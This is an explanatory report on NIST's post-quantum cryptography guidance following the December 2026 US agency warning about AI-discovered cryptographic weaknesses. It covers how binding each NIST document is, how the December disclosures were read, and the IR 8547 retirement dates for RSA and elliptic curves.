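# NIST's guidance on moving to post-quantum cryptography after the December 2026 AI encryption warning

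## The December 2026 warning and the cryptography it concerns

Post-quantum cryptography (PQC) consists of public-key algorithms that run on ordinary computers but should resist attack by both quantum and ordinary computers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency of the US Commerce Department, sets the US standards for these algorithms and publishes guidance on moving to them from older ones, chiefly RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. In 2023 the National Security Agency (NSA) was already telling organizations to inventory their cryptography and plan its replacement. The move became more urgent in December 2026, when US agencies announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. The agencies did not name the algorithms, and they asked industry to speed up the move.

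NIST wrote most of its guidance before that announcement to address a different danger, the arrival of a large quantum computer. How useful the guidance is now depends on what the older algorithms do and how they can fail.

### What public-key cryptography does

Ciphers such as AES (the Advanced Encryption Standard) are symmetric, meaning that the same secret key encrypts and decrypts a message. They are fast and encrypt most of the data in protected traffic. But a browser and a bank's server that have never been in contact share no secret key, and if one sent the other a key unprotected, anyone monitoring the connection could copy it. Public-key cryptography solves this problem by giving a party a pair of keys, a private one that it keeps and a public one that anyone may see. These pairs are used for key establishment and digital signatures, both of which matter throughout NIST's guidance.

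Key establishment is the step in which two parties agree on a secret key for encrypting their traffic. In the elliptic-curve version, the curve supplies a finite set of points and a rule for adding two points to get a third, and everyone knows a starting point *G*. The browser picks a secret number *a* and sends *aG*, the sum of *a* copies of *G*. The server picks a secret number *b* and sends *bG*. The browser then multiplies *bG* by *a*, the server multiplies *aG* by *b*, and both get the same point, *abG*, from which they derive an AES key. An eavesdropper sees *aG* and *bG* but needs *a* or *b* to compute *abG*. Recovering *a* from *aG* is the discrete logarithm problem, and on a 256-bit curve the best published methods for ordinary computers take about 2¹²⁸ steps, far more than anyone can run.

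A digital signature is a value that proves who issued a message, certificate or piece of software and that nobody has changed it since. An RSA signer picks two large primes, publishes their product *N* along with an exponent *e*, and keeps a matching exponent *d* private. To sign, the signer reduces the document to a short fingerprint *h* (a hash), raises *h* to the power *d*, and keeps the remainder on division by *N*. Anyone can raise that signature to the power *e*, again keep the remainder, and check that *h* comes back. Producing the signature takes *d*, and the best known way for an outsider to get *d* is to factor *N*. (Real systems add padding and other precautions.)

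Signatures stop an impostor from posing as the bank. The browser accepts the bank's public key because a certificate authority has signed a certificate for it, and the browser carries the authority's "root" key. Phones and routers check signatures in the same way before installing an update. An attacker can read traffic by breaking key establishment, and can impersonate a server or pass off malicious software as genuine by breaking signatures.

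### Why quantum computers threaten RSA and elliptic curves more than AES

RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring, which can be done by finding the period of a repeating sequence. For *N* = 15, the successive powers of 7 leave remainders of 7, 4, 13 and 1 when divided by 15, and then the sequence repeats, so its period is 4. Raising 7 to half the period gives 7² = 49, and the numbers on either side of it, 48 and 50, share the factors 3 and 5 with 15, respectively. This method fails for some starting numbers, in which case another is tried. When *N* has 617 digits, the size used in a 2,048-bit RSA key, the period is so long that no published method lets an ordinary computer find it in a useful amount of time.

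The mathematician Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a quantum computer could find the period. It would evaluate the powers for a superposition of many exponents, and the quantum Fourier transform would then make the wrong answers for the period cancel and the right ones reinforce each other. The number of steps grows only modestly with the length of the key, so longer keys add little protection. The same method breaks elliptic-curve cryptography. If *A* = *aG* is a public key, the sum *xG* + *yA* stays the same whenever *x* drops by *a* and *y* rises by one, and finding that repetition reveals the private number *a*.

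*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) calls algorithms with this weakness quantum-vulnerable. Nobody has publicly shown a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC), meaning one large and reliable enough to exploit the weakness. The White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026) also uses the term CRQC.

AES has no known repeating structure of this kind. The best general quantum attack on it is a search method that Lov Grover published in 1996, which finds a 128-bit key in roughly 2⁶⁴ steps. These steps have to run one after another, so a hundred quantum computers working side by side would finish only about ten times sooner than one. Against a 256-bit key, the attack needs about 2¹²⁸ steps. The migration is therefore mostly about public-key algorithms, and symmetric encryption needs at most a longer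 key.

AES still depends on public-key cryptography in one respect, because the two parties usually use it to establish their AES key. An attacker who can break that step, even years later, obtains the key and doesn't need to attack AES itself. "Harvest now, decrypt later" means recording encrypted data today to read once the encryption can be broken, and NSA (2026) stated as fact in its December release that adversaries are already collecting such data. Upgrading both ends of a connection protects only data sent afterwards, because, as the security engineer Ryan Hurst notes in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (2026), anyone who recorded the earlier traffic still has their copy.

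Signatures are different, because a forgery made in 2035 cannot deceive a browser that checked a certificate in 2026. Key establishment is therefore usually considered more urgent. Devices still in use when forgery becomes possible are an exception, particularly if the key they use to check their firmware can't be replaced.

### November 30 to December 5

On November 30, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, published results on lattice cryptography. Lattices are the mathematical basis of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, NIST's main new standards for key establishment and signatures. Otto (2026) reported in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that unreleased Claude models had found a theoretical quantum attack. Anthropic had shown the work two weeks earlier to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside cryptographers. In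 CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), they concluded that the new attack needs far more computation against the NIST standards than the best known attacks, and they recommended continuing the migration.

Two days later, on December 2, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director jointly warned that American "SI" companies had "disclosed discoveries that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI in general, and does not imply AI smarter than people. NIST used the abbreviation a day later without spelling it out, which is confusing for anyone who reads its statement first. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, replaced it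 with "[AI]" when quoting the agencies.

NSA also issued its own release and technical advisory that day for the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems, which are US government systems for military, intelligence or similarly sensitive work. It told them to "immediately accelerate" the transition. It said they should find out where they use public-key algorithms, signatures and firmware checks, put quantum-resistant requirements into their contracts, and plan to replace equipment that they cannot update. NSA singled out firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust (the built-in keys from which a device starts checking its software) because a bad choice at purchase can last as long as the device.

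The advisory is a six-step list that begins with an inventory, according to the R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026). Much of it restates the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite (CNSA) 2.0, NSA's existing list of approved algorithms, which applies to new national security purchases from January 1, 2027. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, noted that the advisory appeared 30 days before that date. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that the guidance lets systems that cannot change at once temporarily use older algorithms with longer keys, including 3,072-bit RSA.

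The warning drew support within hours. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed it in a joint statement (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*), and British and Australian agencies were among those urging faster adoption of post-quantum cryptography (Kovacs, 2026, *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*).

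On December 3, NIST (2026) published a short statement expressing confidence in its post-quantum standards and asking organizations to speed up their migration. The same day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. Whitehouse said "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

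In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that the government had been referring to weaknesses that researchers at the two firms had found separately while testing unreleased models. Both firms supported the call to move quickly and brought forward their own migrations.

### Two separate discoveries

Much of the early coverage treated NSA's push and Anthropic's disclosures about the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA as one story, although there were already signs that they were separate. Matishak and Martin pointed out that NSA spoke of "companies", plural, and left the lattice-based standards in its guidance unchanged. Otto presented the push as following the disclosures, which was a natural guess on December 2 because the agencies had given no details and the lattice papers were two days old.

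A day later, Whitehouse told reporters that the discovery concerned different algorithms, which are currently in use, and was "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice work. Anthropic and OpenAI then confirmed that the two were unrelated.

| | Lattice results | Undisclosed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Found by | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| Cryptography concerned | Structured lattices, the basis of ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Some of the cryptography now protecting the internet |
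| Needs a quantum computer | Yes, and an enormous computation | Not disclosed |
| Public | Yes, since November 30 | No algorithms, no methods |
| Bearing on NIST's new standards | No practical attack at present (CIRG) | None (Anthropic) |

The undisclosed weaknesses are in the algorithms that the organization is supposed to be leaving, so waiting to migrate prolongs the exposure. A manager who confuses the two stories may conclude that AI has just damaged the replacement algorithms and that it would be wiser to wait.

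### What the agencies and companies are withholding

The public knows little about the undisclosed weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that they lie "in the underlying mathematics and have always existed". If so, a vendor cannot patch them while keeping the same algorithm and key size, and traffic recorded years ago may be exposed along with today's. The companies also wrote that the post-quantum standards rest on different mathematical principles, which do not share the weaknesses.

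Little else is public. The two companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. No agency has named an algorithm, and Whitehouse declined to tell reporters whether the threat involves quantum computers. Hurst noted that the agencies also have not revealed how much security margin the affected algorithms have lost or what an attack would cost. More detail may be slow to come. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) cites a December 6 Reuters report that NSA has shut down the labs' AI research on cryptography and proposed rules for any that continues, including security clearances and a "first look" at findings.

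Practitioners have tried to infer the missing details. The best-argued attempt is by Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, starts from the algorithms that NSA wants operators to look for in their inventories. These include EdDSA signatures and elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, but not RSA. The list therefore includes P-256 and the Curve25519 family, the 256-bit curves used in most connections that have not yet moved to PQC. Valsorda also reasons that a new quantum algorithm would hardly be a "significant threat" without news of progress in building quantum computers, and NSA mentioned none. Valsorda concludes that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers thought, and that the attack runs on ordinary computers.

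Hurst generally trusts Valsorda's judgment but was less confident about what the list showed. NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA with keys of at least 3,072 bits, so those choices would have appeared in the advisory with or without a new attack. This makes the list much weaker evidence of one. Matishak and Martin add that NSA never describes the listed algorithms as broken or weakened, and that none of them was approved for national security systems in the first place.

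Valsorda also observes that NSA now permits a hybrid of Curve25519 and ML-KEM (a scheme in which an attacker must break both parts) after long advising against hybrids. The change suggests haste, but it doesn't show which algorithm is weak, since the ML-KEM half would protect the connection in any case.

People who may know more have also given hints. According to Soghoian, the security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256 is broken, but cautioned that cryptographers use "broken" in a technical sense. An attack that cut the work on a 256-bit curve from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2¹⁰⁰, for example, would count as a break, even though it would still be impractical to run. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that the company had received a briefing, called the matter serious, and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic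 curves are affected.

None of this confirms which algorithms are affected. Prince's assumption is the practical one for planning a migration, and it adds little work because RSA and elliptic curves are both vulnerable to quantum computers and due for replacement anyway. An attack that runs on ordinary computers would change when to migrate more than what to migrate to. It would undo the usual argument that replacing signatures can wait. Hurst explains that once forging signatures is practical on an ordinary computer, an attacker can pose as a server or sign a software update without waiting for a quantum computer. Valsorda, who interprets the evidence about the curves differently, also treats post-quantum authentication as work to do now.

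### How serious officials and experts think it is

The three US agencies wrote on December 2 that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". The same day, NSA, addressing national security systems, called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat". The two assessments are compatible only on a close reading of the first. Valsorda suggests that a threat might be immediate without being widespread if the attack is barely practical and few organizations have the money to run it. Anthropic and OpenAI used similarly limited wording, writing that the findings "aren’t an immediate threat to the public".

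Whitehouse was blunter, telling reporters that "there is no immediate threat" and that people should not worry about the security of their bank accounts. He expected the threat to remain "the domain of national security", beyond the reach of criminals, so his reassurance applies less to a defense contractor than to a retailer.

Several experts thought the public reaction went further than the evidence justified. According to Soghoian, Rob Joyce, formerly of NSA, wrote that people were over-reading the advisories and that the matter was a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency. The experts in Geller's December 3 report saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Two days later, the companies' statement made that view partly out of date by confirming real weaknesses in the mathematics, though not a practical attack. Soghoian worries mainly about a rushed migration, which costs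 more than a planned one and can take down important systems while it is under way. He compares it to doing the Year 2000 repairs without the years of planning and testing.

Little of this was an argument for delay, and Geller's experts still wanted businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly. Hurst guesses that the urgency has an ordinary explanation: AI is getting better at mathematics, and the government knows how long its own systems take to change. He would focus on what organizations buy now and how hard those purchases will be to change later.

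The British position is similar. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, urged organizations with sensitive data, critical systems or complex dependencies to move faster, and recommended a measured approach for most others. The agency kept its existing timetable, and Whitehouse told reporters that its deadlines "aren't optional."

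## What NIST has published and whom it binds

NIST cannot order a private company to replace its encryption. It has some power over federal agencies, but how much depends on the type of document. It publishes its material on post-quantum cryptography mainly as Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS), Special Publications, Internal Reports, Cybersecurity White Papers, and web pages, including a long FAQ. All of these appear under NIST's name and sound about equally official, but an auditor could hold an organization to only a few of them.

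### From binding standards to advice

Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS) rank highest among NIST's publications. The Secretary of Commerce approves them, and federal law makes them compulsory for agencies' systems, except national security systems, which follow NSA's rules. On August 13, 2024, NIST published the three that define the post-quantum algorithms: FIPS 203 (ML-KEM), FIPS 204 (ML-DSA) and FIPS 205 (SLH-DSA, a hash-based signature algorithm). On its public overview page, *Post-quantum cryptography*, NIST calls the three standards mandatory for federal systems and urges organizations in general to start applying them now.

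A FIPS is mandatory, but it specifies how an approved algorithm works and does not necessarily require an agency to stop using an older one. Under FIPS 204, for instance, an agency may sign with ML-DSA, SLH-DSA, or the algorithms in the older FIPS 186-5, which include RSA and elliptic-curve signatures. An agency that still signs with RSA in December 2026 is therefore not violating FIPS 204. The duty to migrate comes from the White House, through Executive Order 14412 and Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memorandum M-26-15, both issued in June 2026. According to Moody and colleagues' summary, the two documents direct agencies to prioritize migrating their most sensitive systems.

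Special Publications in the 800 series contain more detailed rules and recommendations. OMB expects agencies to follow them but leaves some latitude in how. SP 800-227, which NIST finished in September 2025, covers key-encapsulation mechanisms, the family of key-establishment methods that includes ML-KEM. SP 800-131A matters a great deal for the retirement of RSA. According to the security firm Encryption Consulting, it sets the formal approval status of algorithms and key lengths, while the transition report, IR 8547, is guidance. The current version of SP 800-131A dates from 2019. NIST released a draft replacement in October 2024 and had not finalized it by mid-2026.

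Internal Reports mostly record how NIST reached its decisions. NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2017), a running list of its publications on the subject, had 15 entries when the agency updated it in August 2026. Eight were Internal Reports, and six of those were progress reports on NIST's competitions to choose new algorithms. IR 8547 is unusual among them because other people use it to plan around the dates on which NIST intends to retire quantum-vulnerable algorithms.

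NIST proposed those dates because National Security Memorandum 10, which President Biden signed in 2022, required it to propose a retirement timeline within 90 days of publishing the new standards. The draft of IR 8547 appeared on November 12, 2024, 91 days after the standards. In its abstract, NIST described an "expected approach" to the transition. The final version of October 2026 drops the word "expected" and adds that the document supports the executive order and M-26-15.

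IR 8547 is only a report, but M-26-15 gives it a force it would not otherwise have. OMB explicitly told agencies to align their migration plans with the report, according to *NIST IR 8547* (2024, updated June 2026), a page on the consultancy site PostQuantum.com. An agency that ignores IR 8547 is therefore going against OMB's instruction.

NIST's Cybersecurity White Papers are explanatory. The best known on this topic is CSWP 39, a non-binding paper on designing systems so that their algorithms can be replaced. NIST (2025) published the final version in December 2025 and updated it the following June.

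Whether a document is a draft or final matters as much as its series. Two of the three Special Publications on NIST's August list were drafts. Moody and colleagues explain that existing requirements stay in force until NIST completes a new publication, although agencies may want to follow the drafts closely when they plan. A draft can help an agency work out what to buy in two years, for example.

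### Agencies, contractors and private firms

The same document can be an obligation for one organization and background reading for another.

| | Federal civilian agency | Contractor | Private firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIPS | Binding | Binding on systems it runs for an agency, or where the contract requires it | Voluntary, but often built into products |
| SP 800 series | OMB expects compliance, with latitude | Binding where the contract cites it | Voluntary |
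| IR 8547 | OMB tells agencies to align their plans with it | A forecast of what agencies will ask for | A planning aid |
| White papers | Advice | Advice | Advice |
| December 3 statement and FAQ | Advice | Advice | Advice |

A contractor's obligations depend on its work. A company that operates a signature system on an agency's behalf has to meet the same FIPS as the agency. A company that only handles sensitive but unclassified military information is usually bound through its contract. The Pentagon's standard clause requires such companies to follow SP 800-171, which calls for cryptography that has passed NIST's validation program. But a validated product may still use RSA, so a contractor can meet that requirement today without any post-quantum algorithm. Suppliers to national security systems must follow NSA's requirements instead.

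NIST's standards do not directly bind a retailer or a hospital, although a regulator or a large customer may require compliance. More often, the standards reach these organizations through the products they use. NIST notes that the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical protocols, is building the new algorithms into Transport Layer Security (TLS), which protects web traffic. A retailer that updates its web servers may therefore begin using FIPS 203 even if no one on its staff has read the standard. Such a firm is at risk from equipment and custom software that no supplier will update. NIST (2026) released the final IR 8547 on October 27 for technology providers and organizations drawing up their own plans, as well as for agencies.

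### NIST's December 3 statement

On December 3, the day after the other agencies' warning, NIST posted a short statement about the recent research. It said that reports from Anthropic and NSA had shown how badly organizations need the best available cryptography. NIST wrote that it had assessed the results Anthropic reported and "remains confident in the security of our post-quantum cryptography standards." It called on the public and private sectors to take two actions "with both urgency and care."

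NIST called for organizations to "aggressively accelerate" their planned transition to PQC, with priority for high-risk and critical applications and systems. Because AI is supplying ever more capable tools for analysis, NIST also considered it prudent and urgent that the agency and the cryptography community re-evaluate their projections of how long quantum-vulnerable encryption will remain adequate. According to Soghoian's summary, NIST is assessing its current standards for such encryption and will soon release a more aggressive timeline for deprecating them.

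The statement contains no orders. It has less formal weight than a Special Publication, and a company can disregard it without breaking any rule. NIST addressed the call for speed to organizations that already have a transition to accelerate. An organization that has never listed where it uses RSA needs to make that inventory first. NIST did not define "high-risk" or "critical" in the statement. Federal agencies have official categories for their most important systems, but other organizations have to decide for themselves which systems qualify.

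The re-evaluation is a job for NIST and cryptographers, and most organizations can contribute little to it, but its result may matter more than anything else in the statement. IR 8547 was five weeks old when NIST announced that a more aggressive timeline was coming, so organizations budgeting around the October dates should treat them as the latest that NIST is likely to accept. NIST said only that the new timeline would come "soon," and did not say whether all quantum-vulnerable algorithms will get earlier dates or only some. If OMB's instruction to align with IR 8547 extends to a revised edition, the new dates will affect agencies' plans without a new memorandum, although OMB may well write one.

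The usual case for a retirement date depends on guesses about when someone will build a large quantum computer. On December 3 NIST added a second reason, that AI may find better attacks, which forecasts of quantum hardware can't account for.

Soghoian criticizes the statement for omitting what people most wanted to know. Like the other agencies, NIST named no algorithm. Its expression of confidence covers "the recent research results reported by Anthropic," which Soghoian takes to mean the published lattice work, and apparently did not address the undisclosed findings. That reading fits the wording. On that reading, the public assurance that the undisclosed findings don't affect the new standards came from Anthropic and OpenAI two days later, not from NIST, which owns the standards. Soghoian also found no link to the statement on NIST's home page or news pages, which is odd for a statement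 that calls for urgent action by the whole private sector.

### The NCCoE project and its abandoned drafts

NIST's practical advice on migration comes largely from its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a laboratory that works with companies to test security products and show how to use them. NCCoE's *Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* describes a project with two workstreams that aims to shorten the time it takes to replace quantum-vulnerable algorithms.

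The workstream on visibility and risk management, which the center has also called "cryptographic discovery", covers finding where an organization uses cryptography and deciding what to replace first. The center is testing inventory tools and looking at how organizations can use the results to make decisions about risk.

The interoperability and benchmarking workstream is mainly for vendors. Two products can both implement ML-KEM correctly and still fail to connect, for example because they label or package keys differently. In the NCCoE project, vendors agree on a common scope and test their implementations against one another inside widely used protocols. They can fix incompatibilities in a laboratory before the products reach a customer's network, which leaves each customer with less testing to do.

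The center originally planned to collect this work in a practice guide, SP 1800-38. Before 2024 it published three preliminary volumes: an introduction to preparing for the change, one on finding where cryptography is used, and one on testing the draft standards. NIST says in the FAQ that it has no current plan to issue second drafts or final versions of any of them, but on the project page it promises updates on particular topics as white papers, technical notes and informational reports. The center has also published CSWP 48, which maps the project's work to NIST's general frameworks for managing security risk.

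The volumes are still online and are numbered like ordinary Special Publications, so readers should use them with care. The discovery volume is less outdated than the testing volume, since finding RSA in a network has not changed much. The testing volume describes trials of algorithms that NIST had not yet finalized. NIST changed details of ML-KEM before publishing FIPS 203, so software built to the earlier specification will not interoperate with the final standard, and engineers should work from the FIPS. For managers, the bigger problem is that NIST has no finished, step-by-step guide for an organization's whole migration.

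### What the FAQ covers

The nearest substitute is NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions about Post-Quantum Cryptography*, which the NCCoE last updated on December 4. It is meant for anyone who uses public-key cryptography, and readers can submit their own questions and answers through a form. The center groups the questions into six phases of a migration:

1. awareness and preparation
2. discovery and inventory
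3. risk assessment and planning
4. migration execution
5. migration testing
6. validation and monitoring

This is a sensible order of work, and a manager could use it to outline a plan. The answers on cryptographic inventories are detailed and even cover the system logs that show which algorithms are running, but many others consist of only a title and a link.

The three questions about AI belong to the latter group, and NIST answers them only with links. For where to learn more about AI's impact on cryptography, it gives four: a news article on Anthropic's lattice results, CIRG's assessment of them, NIST's own December 3 statement and a radio interview. For "Can AI break encryption?" it gives one article, dated December 2. The question about which parts of a cryptographic system AI puts under pressure links to an article from September, before any of the recent disclosures. NIST may not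 have been free to add much, but even a two-sentence summary of what was already public would have helped.

The FAQ's answer about quantum computers has a different weakness. NIST writes that some people expect a machine capable of breaking current encryption by 2030, many expect one within 15 to 20 years, and others think it will take 30 years or more. It links to several assessments but doesn't attribute any of these estimates. A day earlier, NIST had called for an urgent review of how long the older encryption would remain secure, but someone who reads the FAQ first could easily conclude that there are decades to spare.

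The FAQ also has a timeline of 15 federal policies and resources, from a national security memorandum of January 2022 to several documents of October 2026. The list is useful, but NIST does not indicate which entries are binding, or on whom. It includes an act of Congress and an executive order alongside NIST's announcement that it had selected HQC as a backup algorithm. Seven of the entries concern military or national security systems. A civilian agency can concentrate on the Quantum Computing Cybersecurity Preparedness Act of December 2022, National Security Memorandum 10, Executive Order 14412 and the two OMB memoranda, M-23-02 and M-26-15. The timeline has no entries between December 2022 and March 2025, so it omits the publication of FIPS 203, 204 and 205, without which agencies would have had no new standards to migrate to. The question of which FIPS apply appears only in the last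 of the six phases, long after an organization would need the answer.

### How far to rely on the FAQ

The FAQ is most useful as a directory of other organizations' guidance. NIST refers readers to Canadian and Dutch publications, the European standards body ETSI and several consortia for advice on where to begin a migration, and to the Australian government for questions to ask suppliers. These are reasonable choices, and they could save an organization with no staff cryptographer days of searching.

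The links to vendors need more caution. To explain "harvest now, decrypt later," NIST links to a research paper, a European site, and two companies that sell products for the migration, Palo Alto Networks and Keyfactor. The seven companies on its list of industry responses to Executive Order 14412 all sell security products or services. Their explanations may be accurate, but a vendor has a reason to describe the order as urgent and its own product as the remedy. In IR 8547, Moody and colleagues include the usual disclaimer that naming a product does not imply a recommendation by NIST. Readers should assume the same of the FAQ and check any claim about a legal requirement against the order itself.

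The page also contains mistakes. NIST dates the radio interview about AI and encryption December 4, 2025, which is almost certainly a year too early. It also says that FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for federal use, opened a consultation on its cryptography rules on October 14, 2027, and accepted comments until November 17 of that year, though both dates are still in the future. Readers can easily guess that the interview took place in 2026, but a cloud provider that trusted the FedRAMP dates might think it had almost a year to prepare comments for a consultation that has probably closed. The question about vendors' new target dates appears twice with identical answers, and the page has many typing errors.

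Some of this is due to speed. The December 4 update came two days after the agencies' warning and included NIST's statement, new commitments from Cloudflare, Amazon and Google, and a policy from Google's Chrome browser team dated that same day. A formal NIST publication requires drafting, public comment and editorial review, and IR 8547 took almost two years to get from draft to final. The FAQ is therefore useful for finding out what changed this week. Before spending money or certifying compliance based on an answer, an organization should open the linked document and check who wrote it, when, and whether it is final.

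## The dates to plan against

The US government has set dates for retiring older algorithms and for moving systems to post-quantum cryptography (PQC). Under NIST's IR 8547, RSA and elliptic curves lose their full approval after 2030 and may no longer be used alone after 2035. The White House requires agencies' most important systems to use PQC for key establishment by the end of 2030 and for signatures by the end of 2031. National security systems follow a separate NSA schedule, whose rule for new purchases takes effect on January 1, 2027. The December statements did not change any of these dates, but NIST has said it will bring its own forward.

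### What "deprecated" and "disallowed" mean

The November 2024 draft of IR 8547 uses four terms for an algorithm's status. Agencies may use an "acceptable" algorithm under the ordinary rules. They may also use a "deprecated" one, but it carries some security risk, and the data's owner must examine that risk and decide whether to continue. They may not use a "disallowed" algorithm for the stated purpose. They may use a "legacy use" algorithm only on information that is already protected, for example to decrypt an old file or check an old signature. In NIST's October release, Dustin Moody, the mathematician who heads its work on PQC standards, made the same distinction between algorithms that federal systems may not use after a certain date and those they may use "at the user's own risk."

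"After 2030" means from January 1, 2031, but nobody has to switch off RSA that day. An agency could still run it on a low-risk internal system in 2033 if someone had assessed and accepted the risk. From January 1, 2036, the agency could no longer do so, even if it accepted the risk.

The dates cover nearly all the public-key cryptography in NIST's older standards. Regenscheid (2026), in slides for a March meeting, listed key establishment with RSA, Diffie-Hellman and the related method MQV, the last two over either elliptic curves or ordinary finite fields. The slides also listed RSA signatures and two elliptic-curve signatures, ECDSA and EdDSA. Symmetric algorithms with at least 128 bits of security stay approved.

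### What changed between the draft and the final report

The draft treated strong and weak keys differently. An algorithm has *s* bits of security if breaking it on an ordinary computer takes about 2*ˢ* operations. RSA with a 2,048-bit key has 112 bits of security, while RSA with a 3,072-bit key and the elliptic curve P-256 both have 128. The North American Energy Standards Board (NAESB) reproduced the draft's table of signature algorithms, in which only the 112-bit versions would be deprecated after 2030. Stronger versions would keep full approval through 2035, after which all versions would be disallowed.

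*NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the October 2026 version removes that distinction and deprecates RSA and elliptic curves at all approved key sizes after 2030.

| | Draft, November 2024 | Final, October 2026, according to Ivezic |
|---|---|---|
| 112-bit security, such as RSA-2048 | Deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 | Deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 |
| 128-bit security or more, such as RSA-3072 and P-256 | Disallowed after 2035, with no deprecated stage | Deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 |

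EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) is consistent with this, since it gives one timetable for all quantum-vulnerable algorithms and does not mention key sizes. But this is weak confirmation, because Regenscheid's March slides summarized the draft the same way even though the draft did distinguish between key sizes. An organization with many P-256 certificates should check them against the tables of quantum-vulnerable algorithms in section 4.1 of the final report before it settles a budget.

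If Ivezic is right, the change matters most to organizations that thought they had already done enough. Replacing RSA-2048 with RSA-3072 gave five more years of full approval under the draft but gives no extra time under the final report. That replacement therefore makes little sense as a separate project, except as the stopgap that NSA allows on national security systems.

The draft's 2030 date is more lenient than NIST's earlier plan, which was to disallow 112-bit public-key algorithms on January 1, 2031. NIST chose to deprecate them instead because organizations would be moving to PQC in those same years, and many would otherwise have had to replace RSA-2048 with something stronger and then replace that too.

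EconoTimes explains the five years between the two stages as extra time for lower-risk systems and older technology. NIST estimates that the new algorithms could take 10 to 20 years to spread through deployed technology, which means 2034 to 2044 if counted from the standards' publication in August 2024. Meeting even the 2035 date would require a migration near the fast end of that estimate.

NIST wrote in the draft that its guidance for particular applications could set dates earlier than 2035. It expected to start with key establishment in interactive protocols such as TLS, because of the "harvest now, decrypt later" threat. NIST still plans to update its TLS guidance, according to EconoTimes. Web teams should watch for that update as well as changes to IR 8547.

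### The argument on NIST's forum

Moody (2024) announced the draft on NIST's public PQC mailing list under the misnumbered subject line *NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*. The thread drew objections from both directions.

Mike Gardiner replied that it seemed odd to treat an algorithm as acceptable until a few months before NIST disallowed it. Gardiner suggested that NIST might do better to mark all the algorithms as deprecated in 2030 or 2033. According to Ivezic, the final report does this.

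The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein, who designed Curve25519, wanted a much faster timetable for retiring elliptic curves used alone, and a clear statement that the timetable did not apply to hybrids of a curve and a post-quantum algorithm. He argued that a hybrid is no more vulnerable to quantum computers than its post-quantum half, and that recommending hybrids would get people to move sooner.

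NIST granted the second request the next day. Regenscheid said the 2035 cutoff was not meant for hybrids containing an approved post-quantum algorithm, provided the combination stays secure even if only the approved part is secure. He offered to clarify this in the report. Ivezic finds that the final version confirms a way for hybrid key exchange to pass FIPS 140, NIST's validation standard for cryptographic products.

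NIST gave Bernstein much less on his first request. The final report brings forward the date for deprecating 256-bit curves, but federal agencies may keep using them alone, at their own risk, until the end of 2035. NIST made that choice five weeks before the December warning. If Valsorda is right that the undisclosed attack concerns those curves, the choice will look wrong, and NIST's promised faster timeline may end up close to what Bernstein asked for in 2024.

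Hybrids could cause buyers a smaller timing problem. A hybrid connection produces two secrets, joins them end to end, and derives its keys from the result. At the time of the draft, NIST required the first secret to come from an approved method. Arne Padmos pointed out that a proposed TLS standard therefore put the ML-KEM secret first when pairing ML-KEM with Curve25519, but put the P-256 secret first in the P-256 version. Darren Johnson, of the defense and technology company Thales, asked what would happen to the P-256 version once P-256 lost its approval. Russ Housley warned that every implementer might have to change working software. NIST wrote in the draft that it would widen the rule to let ML-KEM supply the first secret, but this helps only designs that put the ML-KEM secret first. A buyer who expects equipment to last past 2035 should ask the vendor which secret the equipment puts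 first.

Moody's thread also drew the opposite complaint, that NIST was asking too much. John Mattsson of Ericsson, the telecoms equipment maker, welcomed a clear end date but later passed on the company's view that a single timetable for everything could do serious economic and security damage. Much deployed hardware cannot be updated, and an organization that wanted only "acceptable" algorithms would have to replace almost all of it before 2031. Mattsson asked why a colleague's internet-connected toaster should follow the same schedule as systems that protect highly classified data for decades.

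Sebastien Riou of PQShield, which sells post-quantum products, warned that a few minutes on a quantum computer might be enough to recover the key that signs the toaster's software. An attacker could then plant malware in every unit sold, and thousands of toasters switching on and off together could strain the power grid. Sophie Schmieg of Google replied that NIST has no authority over a toaster unless someone is trying to sell it to the US government.

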